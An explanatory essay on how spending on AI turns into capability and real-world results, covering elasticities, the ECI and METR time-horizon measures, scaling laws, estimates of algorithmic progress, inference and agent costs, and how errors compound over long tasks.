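# How spending on AI capability turns into real-world results, and how the return changes as AI becomes more capable

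## What does it mean to ask about the return on AI capability?

The return on AI capability is the practical benefit of making artificial intelligence systems more capable, such as working hours saved, goods produced, money earned or discoveries made. AI developers spend money on computer chips, data and staff to build better models, and customers use those models to get work done. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about how the return changes as AI becomes more capable. Some expect each improvement to bring less benefit than the one before, much as each extra bag of fertiliser adds less to a crop. Others expect the benefit to jump once a system can do a whole job without help, or to grow as AI takes over the research that produces better AI. Who is right affects how much it makes sense to spend on AI and what a system far more capable than any person could accomplish.

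### Three links in a chain

AI developers spend money on compute (the calculation that chips perform), data, and researchers' time, and the prices of these inputs change. A developer that doubles its budget in a year when chips get cheaper and salaries rise can end up with more than twice the compute or less than twice the staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of spending to measure the increase in research effort. They add that no existing price index is suitable, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not.

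Inputs then produce capability, which here means what a model can do on a test. Developers can raise capability by using more training compute, which is the calculation used to build a model. They can also raise it through algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. A third way is to let a finished model calculate for longer on each task, which takes more inference compute.

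Capability produces real-world results when people use a model to achieve something outside a test. A model that writes better code than its predecessor saves time only if somebody gives it work, checks the output and puts it to use.

Spending on AI can have diminishing returns in capability without having diminishing returns in real-world results. Ten times the compute might raise a model's test scores only slightly, but that gain may be just enough to make the model usable for preparing taxes, and then the money was well spent.

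### Marginal return and elasticity

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on AI services, which saves its staff 100,000 hours. When it raises the budget to $11 million, the saving rises to 104,000 hours. The average return on the first $10 million is 10,000 hours per million. The marginal return, which is the extra result from one more unit of an input, is only 4,000 hours for the eleventh million. Each hour saved by the full $11 million costs about $106 on average, but the extra hours saved by the last million cost $250 each. If an hour of staff time is worth $150 to the company, the last million costs more than the time it saves is worth, even though the budget as a whole still pays for itself.

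Marginal returns are awkward to compare between links, since one comes in hours per million dollars and another in test points per unit of compute. Economists get round this with elasticity, the percentage change in a result when an input rises by one percent and other inputs stay fixed. In the example 10 percent more money brought 4 percent more hours, an elasticity of about 0.4. For a result Y and an input X, Cunningham and colleagues write

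ε = (∂Y/∂X) · (X/Y) = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X,

so the elasticity is the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic. If Y = Xᵃ, the elasticity equals a everywhere along the curve. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the input doubles the result; below 1, doubling the input less than doubles it.

The elasticities along a chain multiply. If 1 percent more money buys 1 percent more compute, 1 percent more compute raises capability by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more capability saves 0.8 percent more hours, then 1 percent more money saves 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 percent more hours, which matches the company's figure. If those numbers held over a long stretch, doubling the budget would multiply the hours saved by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. One low elasticity is enough to make the total low. If the last one were 0.08 instead of 0.8, the total would fall to 0.04, even if the developer were just as good at turning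 compute into capability. Cunningham and colleagues let elasticities change over time, because a link weakens when some other necessary input runs short.

### Where the question comes from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers later identified the premise this argument depends on, which is that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast this as a question about investment. He used the phrase "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much additional mental work a system gets back when it puts mental work into making its successor larger, faster or better designed.

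He used a nuclear reactor to illustrate the stakes, though he said he was not arguing by analogy. In a reactor, each neutron causes fissions that release, on average, k new neutrons. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The first human-made reactor to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

Yudkowsky sketched three cases for AI. If k is well below 1, computing power must grow exponentially to give a linear gain in performance, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to economic growth gradually, which is roughly the position he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. If k is far above 1, a system improves itself so fast that the rest of the world has little time to react. Yudkowsky cited evidence from human evolution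 and computer chess, but he mainly asked each side to write down its return curve so that the historical record could rule some of them out.

That question concerns a loop, in which capability comes back as more capability. Later discussion on LessWrong, a web forum, separated it from the question of how much more a system can bring about in the world when its cognitive ability rises. The answers can differ. A system might find it easy to improve its own design and still gain little from that when it has to test a drug, because patients take as long to respond as they ever did. The same discussion proposed asking about returns separately over six capability intervals, or stretches of the scale of cognitive ability:

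- from below human level to nearly human
- from nearly human to the level of a human beginner
- from a beginner to the median professional
- from the median professional to an expert
- from an expert to superhuman ability
- from superhuman ability to strongly superhuman ability

The list only puts the levels in order. Nobody has shown that the step from beginner to professional is as large as the step from professional to expert.

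### Measuring capability

Most attempts to put numbers on the scale start from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a score. A single benchmark has a short useful life, since early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, joins 41 benchmarks into one scale. Where the same models have taken two benchmarks, Epoch can infer which is harder, and a model earns a higher ECI by doing well on the harder ones. The expected score of a model m on a benchmark b is

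score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b the steepness with which scores rise on that benchmark. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, works through a case with α_b = 1. A score of 88 percent places a model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a score of 27 percent places a model 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart.

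Epoch then stretches and shifts the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7. Epoch calls absolute ECI values meaningless and recommends using them only to compare models.

The other common yardstick is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times skilled people on the tasks and runs each model around eight times on each one. According to Epoch AI, METR then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

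When models succeed at a task, they are usually much faster than humans, so the time horizon is not the length of time a model can work alone, though people often read it that way (METR, 2026). The estimates are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, so the same model can be in the professional interval for programming and below the beginner level for kitchen work.

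### Why "diminishing" depends on the scale

Either measure can rank models, but judging whether progress is slowing requires comparing the sizes of the gaps between them, which depend on the measure used. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The table applies that conversion to four hypothetical models, each costing $1 billion more than the one before.

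| Cost of model | ECI | Gain in ECI | 50% time horizon | Gain in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 130 | | 15 minutes | |
| $2 billion | 145 | 15 points | 2 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| $3 billion | 155 | 10 points | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| $4 billion | 160 | 5 points | 16 hours | 8 hours |

Across the same four models, the marginal return on a billion dollars shrinks from 15 to 5 when measured in ECI points, but grows from under 2 to 8 when measured in hours.

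Epoch does claim that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on its own scale. Lewis replies that the even spacing comes from the logistic curve that Epoch assumed. A straight line cut off at 0 and 1 fits the benchmark data about as well, explaining 87 percent of the variation, compared with 86 percent for the logistic curve. He grants that switching curves would change the details more than the broad trend. He worries more that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the measure changes along with the models.

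Reading the hours literally also produces odd results. Lewis cites 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The difference is 426 minutes, so on this scale a single version update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress. Lewis concedes that this comparison may be unfair. On the 80% horizon, the same update is only 40 percent as large as all the progress before it, and estimates at the top of the range are very uncertain. But he finds the same oddity in other pairs of models and offers a plausible explanation. The time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability appear as repeated doublings of the time horizon.

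There is some justification for measuring a model's capability by the hours of work it can take on. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a model that can take on tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. METR warns against that inference because even if a better model needs human help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take longer. Lizka (2026) argues more generally in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that arithmetic on scores is meaningless unless the scores have natural units, which most lack.

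Even in percentage terms, the return can look explosive or almost zero depending on how capability is defined. Using Epoch's data and defining capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of capability to training compute is around 6.5. If capability is defined as the ECI itself, the same data give an elasticity of 6.5/150, or about 0.04, for a model that scores 150.

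The effect of compute on results doesn't depend on how capability is scaled. Its elasticity is the product of the elasticity between compute and capability and the elasticity between capability and results, and any rescaling that multiplies the first divides the second by the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues note this cancellation for the feedback loop in their own model, and it holds for any chain that passes through capability. There is therefore a definite answer to how many more hours a further billion dollars will save, even if nobody knows it yet, but whether capability has diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure it.

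### Money as the measure of results

Real-world results have better units than capability does. Hours and patents can be counted, but only money puts a saved hour, a sold product and a new drug on one scale, and it can be spent on more chips or more staff. Lewis finds fault with every scale of capability and settles on economic measures as the least bad. The amount a customer would pay for an upgraded model shows what the upgrade is worth to that customer, though it may not show how much more capable the model is.

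Competition widens the gap between what customers would be willing to pay and what they actually pay. Suppose a model drafts a contract and saves a lawyer two hours, worth $300. A sole supplier might charge $200. After several rivals release equally good models, the price might fall to $5, near the cost of running the model. An analyst who measured the return on capability from the suppliers' accounts would see revenue per contract drop by more than 97 percent and conclude that the return had nearly vanished, even though the lawyer still saves two hours.

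The $295 that the lawyer now keeps is consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. Cunningham and colleagues think AI developers' revenue is likely only a small share of the value their products create. They cite online experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much money people would accept to give up AI chatbots. The estimated surplus substantially exceeded the firms' revenues. These estimates rest on choices people made in an experiment, so they are less certain than sales figures, but sales figures leave out the surplus.

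Prices are also a poor guide to difficulty. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known fees. According to METR, the models' success rate did not correlate with the fee, although one would expect higher-paid jobs to take an engineer longer and be harder for a model. METR still cannot explain the lack of correlation.

Revenue can also make the return look too large. If an advertising agency with a better model wins clients from an agency without one, its income rises and its rival's falls, but the country may have no more useful advertising than before. In markets where the winner takes most of the money, small differences in ability lead to large differences in income. Lewis gives the example of Zinedine Zidane, who did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional footballer, though the best players' lifetime earnings are orders of magnitude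 higher than those of the rest. Similarly, a developer with a slightly better model may collect revenue that a close competitor would otherwise have earned. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, output can represent either a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. The elasticity of output with respect to capability could easily be high for the firm and close to zero for the country.

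## How much capability does more spending buy?

Developers build a language model by training it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Researchers call the average error of those predictions the loss. As training compute grows, the loss falls along a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

L(C) = E + k · C⁻ᵃ

Here C is the training compute and L is the loss. Researchers find the constants E, k and a by fitting the curve to models they have trained. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, k · C⁻ᵃ, is the avoidable error. If a is 0.15, then 1 percent more compute lowers the avoidable error by about 0.15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues still regard Chinchilla, a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, as the basic model. Chinchilla has separate terms for model size and the amount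 of data, but it reduces to the formula above, with a at roughly 0.15, if the developer divides compute well between the two.

Suppose a developer has spent $1 million on compute and the avoidable error is 1.00. Cutting the error to 0.75 takes (1/0.75)^(1/0.15), or about 6.8 times, the compute, which raises total spending to $6.8 million. Going from 0.75 to 0.50 multiplies the total by 15, to $102 million, and going from 0.50 to 0.25 multiplies it by another 102, to $10.3 billion. The three improvements are equal in size, but the last costs more than a thousand times as much as the first. The example assumes that the price of compute and the training methods stay the same, but in practice both have improved quickly.

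### Fifteen ECI points for ten times the compute

Customers care about what a model can do, which the loss only loosely indicates. Cunningham and colleagues compared models and estimated an elasticity of 6.5, meaning that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points each time compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. Ten times the compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points, and twice the compute adds about 4.5. At roughly 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, ten times the compute makes the horizon about eight times as long.

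On this scale, the marginal return is inversely proportional to what the developer has already spent. Another $1 million adds about 0.065 points to a $100 million training run, but only 0.0065 points to a $1 billion run. The total still has no ceiling, because a logarithm keeps growing, whereas the loss can never drop below E. Cunningham and colleagues report that the relationship has looked close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude of compute, so each tenfold increase has added about as many points as the one before. They add that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, so a recent bend in the line would be hard to see.

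The slope is roughly consistent with the recent pace of progress. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, which at 6.5 points per factor of e should add 9 to 10.5 points a year. If algorithmic progress also cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, that has the same effect as tripling compute and adds another 7 points, for a total of 16 to 18 points a year. By Epoch AI's scores, the best models have gained about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024.

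A very different pair of figures also fits the ECI trend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) puts algorithmic progress at about 10 times a year, which would give 15 points a year with no growth in compute. It also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The two accounts would lead a developer to opposite conclusions about whether to buy more chips, and the ECI trend can't show which is right. The slope may also be too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a simple comparison across models can count gains from better methods as gains from compute.

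### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The figure of 3 times a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, for models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a capability that costs $90 million in compute this year would cost $30 million next year and $10 million the year after. The study found that a wide range of rates fit its data, depending on which of dozens of statistical models it used.

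Across the studies that Epoch AI later reviewed, the error bars on the gain from better methods run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training (later training on, for example, mathematics and coding problems), is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. At 6.5 ECI points per factor of e, that interval means better methods alone might be adding 4.5 to 25 points a year.

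Much of the disagreement comes from limited data. Estimating the rate requires each model's training compute, capability and release date, but developers often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too soon to measure capability over long periods. Some researchers pick a capability level and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. Each line may be based on only a few models, and the result is occasionally absurd, such as compute requirements falling 30,000-fold a year. Others fit an equation that links compute, capability and time, so their estimate depends on the equation they choose. One Epoch AI paper assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of Cunningham's, argued that without this assumption the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

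The studies also measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, fitted its line to the models that had reached each level with the least compute so far. The estimate therefore applies to developers who are catching up, which can be easier than leading. A follower can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute.

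Better data may explain a large part of what researchers have counted as better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency had improved 10 times a year, the total gain would be about a million times. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by the models' designs, which look fairly similar. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the progress came largely from data, as developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text that targets the skills they want.

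Some improvements also work better in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and found a combined gain of less than 10-fold. They estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another 10-fold, which left most of the gain unexplained. They then accounted for much of the gap with experiments at several scales. In a training run of 10¹⁵ calculations, a transformer, the design behind current language models, needs 6.3 times less compute than the design it replaced, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations it needs 26 times less.

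If this pattern holds for large models, a developer who freezes the compute budget can't count on the full rate of algorithmic progress, because some of the gain arrives only with bigger runs. Adding 7 points for algorithms to 9 or 10 for compute would then be too simple, since part of the 7 comes from using more compute. But the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ calculations, and the researchers extrapolated the curves roughly 100,000-fold, to 10²³. The study also left out gains from post-training and better data.

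### Experiments, data and staff

The final training run is a small part of what a developer pays for. Epoch AI estimated that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final runs of models it released. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of models.

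So if a final run costs $100 million in compute, the research behind it may cost another $900 million. The price of further capability depends on whether the experiments have to grow with the final run. If they do, the next 15 ECI points raise the total compute bill from $1 billion to $10 billion. If the developer can reuse what it learned from earlier experiments, the bill might rise to less than $2 billion. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far researchers' work can substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. Part of the research budget now pays for AI labour. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

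Shares of compute aren't the same as shares of spending, because developers also pay for staff and data. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of developing a model. Developers publish almost nothing about what they spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion when Millidge wrote, and he believed most of it came from large AI developers. Epoch AI puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. This includes reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a reward for success.

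A scaling law based only on training compute leaves out all of this spending. If a developer spent an extra billion on data and its model improved at constant compute, an outside analyst would record the gain as algorithmic progress. The 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute are therefore the return on that one input, and the return on a developer's whole budget could be higher or lower.

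### Training compute and inference compute

Reasoning models use extra inference compute to write out long chains of intermediate steps, and longer chains often give better answers. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. About 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from around 20 to around 80 percent. About 100 times more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct solutions, raised it only from around 33 to around 66 percent.

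Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, concluded that it would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks the model can already do. It puts little weight on the 10,000 figure, because Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on OpenAI charts that had no numbers on their horizontal axes. In another study, at much smaller scale, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also enables models to do tasks that they could not have done before with any amount of extra inference.

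For training in general the exchange rate looks better. Cunningham and colleagues describe the amount of useful AI labour as

N = K · Cᵞ,

where K is the inference compute, C is capability, again taken as e raised to the power of the ECI, and γ says how much a better model is worth relative to more copies of the existing one. Estimates based on work from 2023 put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. One additional ECI point is then worth 16 to 35 percent more inference compute. Ten times more training compute, at 15 points, is worth roughly 9 to 90 times more inference. They warn that these estimates are out of date and combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

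The choice also depends on how much people will use the model. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every task. Suppose an additional $90 million of training cuts the inference cost of a task from $1 to 10 cents. The training pays for itself after 100 million tasks. If the model will do only a million tasks, using longer chains of reasoning is far cheaper.

### Cheaper at a fixed level, dearer at the frontier

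The price of a given level of capability has fallen, while the cost of running frontier models has risen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running models on benchmarks in science, competition mathematics and software engineering from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied historical prices per token (a piece of text that a model reads or writes) by the number of tokens each model used. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and used more tokens to reason.

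If the best available score costs $1,000 today, the same score will cost $100 to $200 in a year at these rates, while the new best score will cost $3,000 to $18,000. A company's translation bill will therefore fall if it needs only a fixed quality, but rise if it insists on the best model each year.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall in price per year to algorithmic progress in running models. To isolate this effect, they looked at open-weight models, which leave little room for high profit margins because any provider can run them, and then removed the effect of falling hardware prices. Cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest of the overall decline. The price fell fastest at high scores, dropping 31-fold a year in the top range on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest range.

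They also found that when spending per test stayed the same, progress on GPQA-Diamond was only about half as fast, so about half of the measured improvement accompanied higher inference spending. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering, possibly because reinforcement learning had raised those scores without directly raising the cost of inference. A chart of GPQA-Diamond scores by release date therefore overstates what a user with a fixed budget gained.

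Counting tokens matters because a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per answer. A reasoning model may cost half as much per token but use ten times as many tokens, making each answer five times as expensive. Earlier studies based only on prices per token found much steeper price declines, up to 900-fold a year at some performance levels.

The per-task evidence is still unsettled. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index that adjusts for quality, much as statisticians do for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year, but it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models entering at similar prices. Zhu finds a slower decline than Gundlach partly because Zhu's index averages over the models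 on sale, while Gundlach's main estimate follows the cheapest models at each score.

Zhu's estimate for completed tasks depends on the time window he uses. A single regression over all months from April 2025 gives a rise of 36 percent a year. Seven-month windows, starting in September 2025, give a rise of 120 percent. His preferred thirteen-month windows, which produce figures only from March 2026, give a fall of 38 percent. All three confidence intervals include zero, and Zhu withdrew the decline per task that he had reported in an earlier version. The main weakness is that his token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he applied to all the earlier months.

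Epoch AI reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given performance has fallen much faster, about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data can't test that figure because they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind it. His index also has the problem of scale. When he dropped six benchmarks that may have been in some models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but one estimate of the annual decline per token fell from 59 to 32 percent because the distances between the models had changed.

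### What an hour of agent work costs

Benchmarks with fixed questions can't show how costs change as models take on longer jobs. Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart of how the time horizon grows with spending per task. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it to get an hourly rate that can be compared with a human wage.

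| | Hourly rate on shorter tasks | Hourly rate on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its cheapest | $13 where its progress levels off |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its cheapest | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Human engineer | about $120 | about $120 |

For each model, extra spending at first brings increasing marginal returns, with task length growing faster than cost, but returns diminish after the cheapest point in the table. Ord places saturation where 10 percent more spending lengthens the task by only 1 percent, an elasticity of 0.1. For people, by contrast, an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord took as moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending on inference. He cautioned that the chart covered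 few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates, possibly several times too high.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of AI relative to human labour at each model's 50% time horizon had not increased across successive frontier models. It also recalculated the trend with a cap on spending per task. Even with the cap at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months. This tests Ord's claim more directly than his own chart does, because if high spending had driven the trend, the cap should have slowed it markedly.

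The result is compatible with the rising cost of benchmarks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from using more because the task is larger. GPQA questions don't get longer from year to year, so a higher cost per question means a higher cost for the same size of task. METR's horizon rises when models complete longer tasks, and a four-hour task can reasonably cost more than a ten-minute one.

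Epoch AI also objects that Ord's analysis includes only models that were among the best when they came out, so it shows the price of a new capability but not how that price changes later. Reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The cost fell to a third in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. At the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. The decline may slow, because very small models may never make good agents, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

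Most of the money spent running the newest models can go to failed attempts. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks and estimates costs from list prices. For every model, between 83 and 99 percent of the spending went to tasks it never solved. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't, which came to $838 per success once the failures are included. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 cost $19 per success.

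Those figures imply that Astra solved a little under half of the tasks and hy4 about a fifth. Moving from hy4 to Astra would raise the average cost per attempted task from about $4 to nearly $400. Each additional success would cost around $1,400, compared with Astra's average of $838 per success. A user could lower that cost by trying hy4 first on every task and paying for Astra only when hy4 fails, provided there is a cheap way to detect those failures.

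## Must each further step in capability be worth less than the last?

Each gain of 15 ECI points takes about ten times as much extra compute as the one before. If the gains also became less valuable, spending on AI would soon stop paying off. The LessWrong discussion of capability intervals included an argument that the gains must become less valuable. It concerns how capability turns into results, and uses accurate prediction to represent capability and money to represent results.

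### A payoff with a ceiling

Suppose an insurer sells policies for $100,000 each, and a policy pays out $1,000,000 if the client has an accident. The insurer accepts only clients it predicts will be safe, and its accuracy p is the share of those predictions that come true. The expected profit on a policy is

profit = $100,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000,000.

At 90 percent accuracy the insurer breaks even. It makes $90,000 at 99 percent, $99,000 at 99.9 percent and $99,900 at 99.99 percent. Each step removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, but the gain falls from $90,000 to $9,000 to $900.

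The fixed premium forces this result. An insurer that never made a mistake would still earn only $100,000 per policy, so after 99 percent all later improvements together can add at most $10,000. Any benefit with a ceiling ends up this way, because an endless series of gains can have a finite total only if the gains shrink towards nothing. (Per percentage point instead of per nine, every improvement is worth the same $10,000, which is the problem of scale again.)

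A ceiling doesn't determine where the decline begins. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, equal steps in capability might raise the chance of passing a test question from 5 percent to 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and then 95 percent. The gains grow until the model succeeds half the time, then shrink.

The example also assumes a fixed number of policies. Suppose instead that the insurer can afford $10 million a year in expected claims and has more willing customers than it can serve. At 99 percent accuracy it can sell 1,000 policies and make $90 million. At 99.9 percent it can sell 10,000 and make $990 million, and at 99.99 percent it can sell 100,000 and make almost $10 billion. Each additional nine is worth about ten times as much as the last, until the insurer runs out of customers who will pay $100,000.

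### When every step must succeed

A reply in the same discussion pointed to long chains of reasoning. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. The length that a worker completes half the time is therefore

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

This gives about 7 steps at 90 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. For small error rates, the length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long. Finishing nine jobs out of ten requires much shorter chains, about 10 steps at 99 percent accuracy, but the length still grows about tenfold each time the error rate falls to a tenth.

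| Accuracy per prediction or step | Profit on one insurance policy | Expected value of a 100-step job worth $1,000 | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0 | $0.03 | 7 |
| 99% | $90,000 | $366 | 69 |
| 99.9% | $99,000 | $905 | 693 |
| 99.99% | $99,900 | $990 | 6,931 |

The 100-step job shows that returns don't always grow just because a job is a chain of steps. Its expected value rises by $366, then $539, then only $85, because a customer with a 100-step job doesn't need a worker who can do 7,000 steps. Returns keep growing only if there are longer jobs to do and people will pay more for them.

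In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to argue that tests with short questions can make progress look slower than it is. A model must raise its accuracy per step by 0.54 percentage points to lengthen the job from 64 steps to 128, but by only 0.27 points to double it again to 256. A chart of accuracy per step would therefore flatten while the length of job kept doubling. They suggest that length may be the better guide to economic value.

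### An experiment with a very simple job

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether language models behave as the formula assumes. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so failures came from mistakes in carrying out the steps. The experiment measures how performance on a test changes with model size, and no money or useful output depends on the result.

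In the main comparison, all but the two smallest of the seven models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of giving the correct total. With a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50 percent. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains from size did not appear to diminish, although Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family.

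The models did worse than the formula predicted because their accuracy dropped as the job went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Errors are therefore not independent, because a model is more likely to make a mistake when its earlier mistakes are in the history. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate after a long, error-free history, but past errors still lowered their accuracy.

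Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also helped when models had to do all the additions in one turn. The researchers searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time, and found lengths of 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every step had the same independent chance of error, those lengths would correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 percent. The gap of 0.04 percentage points between the first two would account for a fivefold difference in length.

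These models date from mid-2025, and adding up numbers is an unusually simple task. Sinha and colleagues say that succeeding at it is necessary but not sufficient for succeeding at long real-world tasks, where a model can choose among many actions and sometimes undo a mistake.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

On more realistic tasks nobody can count the steps, but METR has estimates of how long each task takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent, a model that works through a task with tools, has a constant hazard rate. This means that its chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, stays the same throughout the task, with minutes counted in human working time. An agent with a constant rate has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the rate is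 constant, doubling the task length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

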